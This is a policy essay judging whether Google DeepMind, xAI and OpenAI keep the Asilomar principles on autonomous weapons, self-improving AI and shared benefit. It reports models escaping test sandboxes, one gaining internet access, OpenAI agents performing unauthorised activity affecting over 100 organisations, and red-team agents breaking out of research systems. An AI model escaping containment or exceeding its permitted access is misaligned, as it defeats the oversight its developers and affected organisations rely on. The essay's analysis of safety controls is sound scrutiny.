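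The distinction can be small in practice, as a case from Anthropic, which is not one of the companies examined here, shows. After a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used his company's system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. An officer who approves a hundred suggested targets in an hour also makes the final decisions, with an average of 36 seconds for each. Such a system would not count as autonomous under Principle 18, though the officer may add very little to the decisions.

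Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Although the refusal lost Anthropic the contract, it weakens any claim by Google or xAI that a defence customer leaves them no choice.

Google's decision is easier to judge against its own earlier policy than against principle 18. The company clearly reversed that policy when it stopped ruling out weapons. The reversal may make an arms race more likely, since other governments could see American companies' military work as a reason to speed up their own. Hassabis could answer that those governments would build the weapons anyway and that democracies should not fall behind. That may be true, although people on both sides of an arms race usually say it.

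The weapons pledge DeepMind signed in 2018 is stricter and rules out any support for lethal autonomous weapons. Google's change of policy did not release DeepMind from it. Showing a breach would require tracing DeepMind's technology into such a weapon, which military secrecy makes difficult.

The arms race is mainly between governments, and companies cannot conclude a treaty to limit it, though they can refuse to supply the weapons. The Future of Life Institute, one of the sponsors of a forum in New York in September 2026, reported that ministers and United Nations officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that November.

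### Recursive self-improvement

Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve themselves rapidly. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could hardly deny that the principle applies, because such a system would be designed to help build its successors.

The principle permits such systems under strict control, so having the goal does not breach it. The relevant evidence is how OpenAI behaved when its controls failed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment.

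In September another model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown faults, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October. It also barred its most advanced models from the internet during training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

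OpenAI can fairly cite this in its defence. It stopped work it wanted to do, looked for faults beyond the one that had caused the problem, and published much of what it found. The agents did not find an easy way to reach the internet while hiding from OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

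But these measures came after the failures. If OpenAI had been strict earlier, it would have found at least some of the faults before training systems that could exploit them. It had to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems that October. Months earlier, the Future of Life Institute reviewers had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. They also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, its internal body for assessing dangerous models.

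Internal use is especially important here because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it. Ya Libnan reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Keeping such a model from the public removes some dangers, but not the one principle 22 addresses.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed stricter rules for all AI developers in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because they thought people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This resembles a safety case, the documented argument operators make that a nuclear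 plant or other hazardous equipment is safe enough to run.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI favoured perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two words of a text, the product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4. This means the average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a rule might require new safeguards whenever the perplexity of a developer's model fell below a set level.

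*OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, identified several gaps in the proposal. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Pachocki had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, but it calculates them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

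Amodei proposed a more specific measure the same day: a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The wait would directly limit recursive self-improvement. If the first round of improvement took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, ten rounds would take just under two years. Nine 90-day waits between them would add about 2.2 years. More importantly, waits of that length would limit any laboratory to about four rounds a year, however good its systems became.

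David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. He argued that large laboratories can afford audits but small developers of specialised models cannot. This is a good objection to auditing every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would mainly affect the few companies able to use one advanced model to build another.

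The other laboratories have less to show. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover models in internal use, but they could not tell which of its internal bodies could stop a model without the executives' approval. xAI's published tests for dangerous capabilities included no data on its models' ability to do AI research, which would make self-improvement possible. On a plain reading of principle 22, that is a poor record for Musk's company. Whether it is a breach depends on whether xAI has a system designed to improve itself, which is difficult to establish without the relevant tests.

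It is unclear whether OpenAI's measures count as "strict". Its two pauses, ban on internet access and extensive search for faults are stricter than anything xAI is known to have done, but much less strict than a rule that nobody may train such a system until outsiders have approved its controls.

### The common good

Under Principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Who would own it depends partly on who controls the companies developing AI now. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Musk controls xAI, and OpenAI changed its structure in 2025.

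A charity controlled OpenAI, and until October 2025 investors in its commercial arm could earn only a limited return. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the charity. That month, OpenAI turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%.

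Suppose an early investor put $10 million into OpenAI, and the investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion. Under the old structure, the investor could keep at most $1 billion, and the charity would get the other $2 billion. Under the new one, the investor keeps all $3 billion. If the investment had returned only $500 million, the cap would have made no difference. It mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, as it might if it built superintelligence.

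In its defence, OpenAI says that it could not raise enough money under the old arrangement and that the foundation still appoints the company's directors. The foundation's shares also gain value as the company grows. The right to appoint directors gives the foundation more formal power than its 26% stake would suggest. But large outside investors put pressure on a company's directors no matter who appointed them.

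Altman warned on 14 September 2026 that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it, or if power ended up with a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Musk said something similar at Asilomar in 2017, and he now has more personal control over a leading AI company than either Altman or Hassabis. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for governance.

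In its November essay, OpenAI argued that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. If several companies had similar systems, no single one could dictate to the rest. This sensibly addresses the worry behind principle 23, but competition also pushes each laboratory to hurry, which makes principle 5 harder to follow. Having several rival owners would also not guarantee that people outside their companies and countries benefited.

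OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. This goes further than principle 23 by including the possibility that a company might never build the system. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether it was surrendering control, and it could easily conclude that its own safeguards were adequate.

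All these companies can still claim to follow principle 23, which does not rule out private ownership. Its wording makes a violation clear only in an extreme case, for example if Musk announced that he was building superintelligence only to benefit his shareholders.

### Whether signing made a difference

Even a clear record of good or bad conduct would not show what effect signing had. People who signed may already have cared about safety and might have behaved the same way without signing. Nobody can observe how Google DeepMind would have behaved if its founder had refused to sign, or how xAI would have behaved if its founder had never heard of the principles.

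Comparing companies does not resolve this. In the summer 2026 index, the two companies led by confirmed signatories, Google DeepMind and xAI, averaged 1.33, and the other seven averaged 1.26. That difference is much smaller than the one between the two signatories' companies, which scored 2.01 and 0.65.

The result also depends on one uncertain signature. If Altman signed, OpenAI belongs in the signatories' group, which would then average 1.65, against 1.09 for the remaining six companies. The gap between the groups would be 0.56 points instead of 0.07. Better evidence would come from inside the labs, such as a record of a manager delaying a release or keeping a safety team because the company's founder had endorsed the principles.
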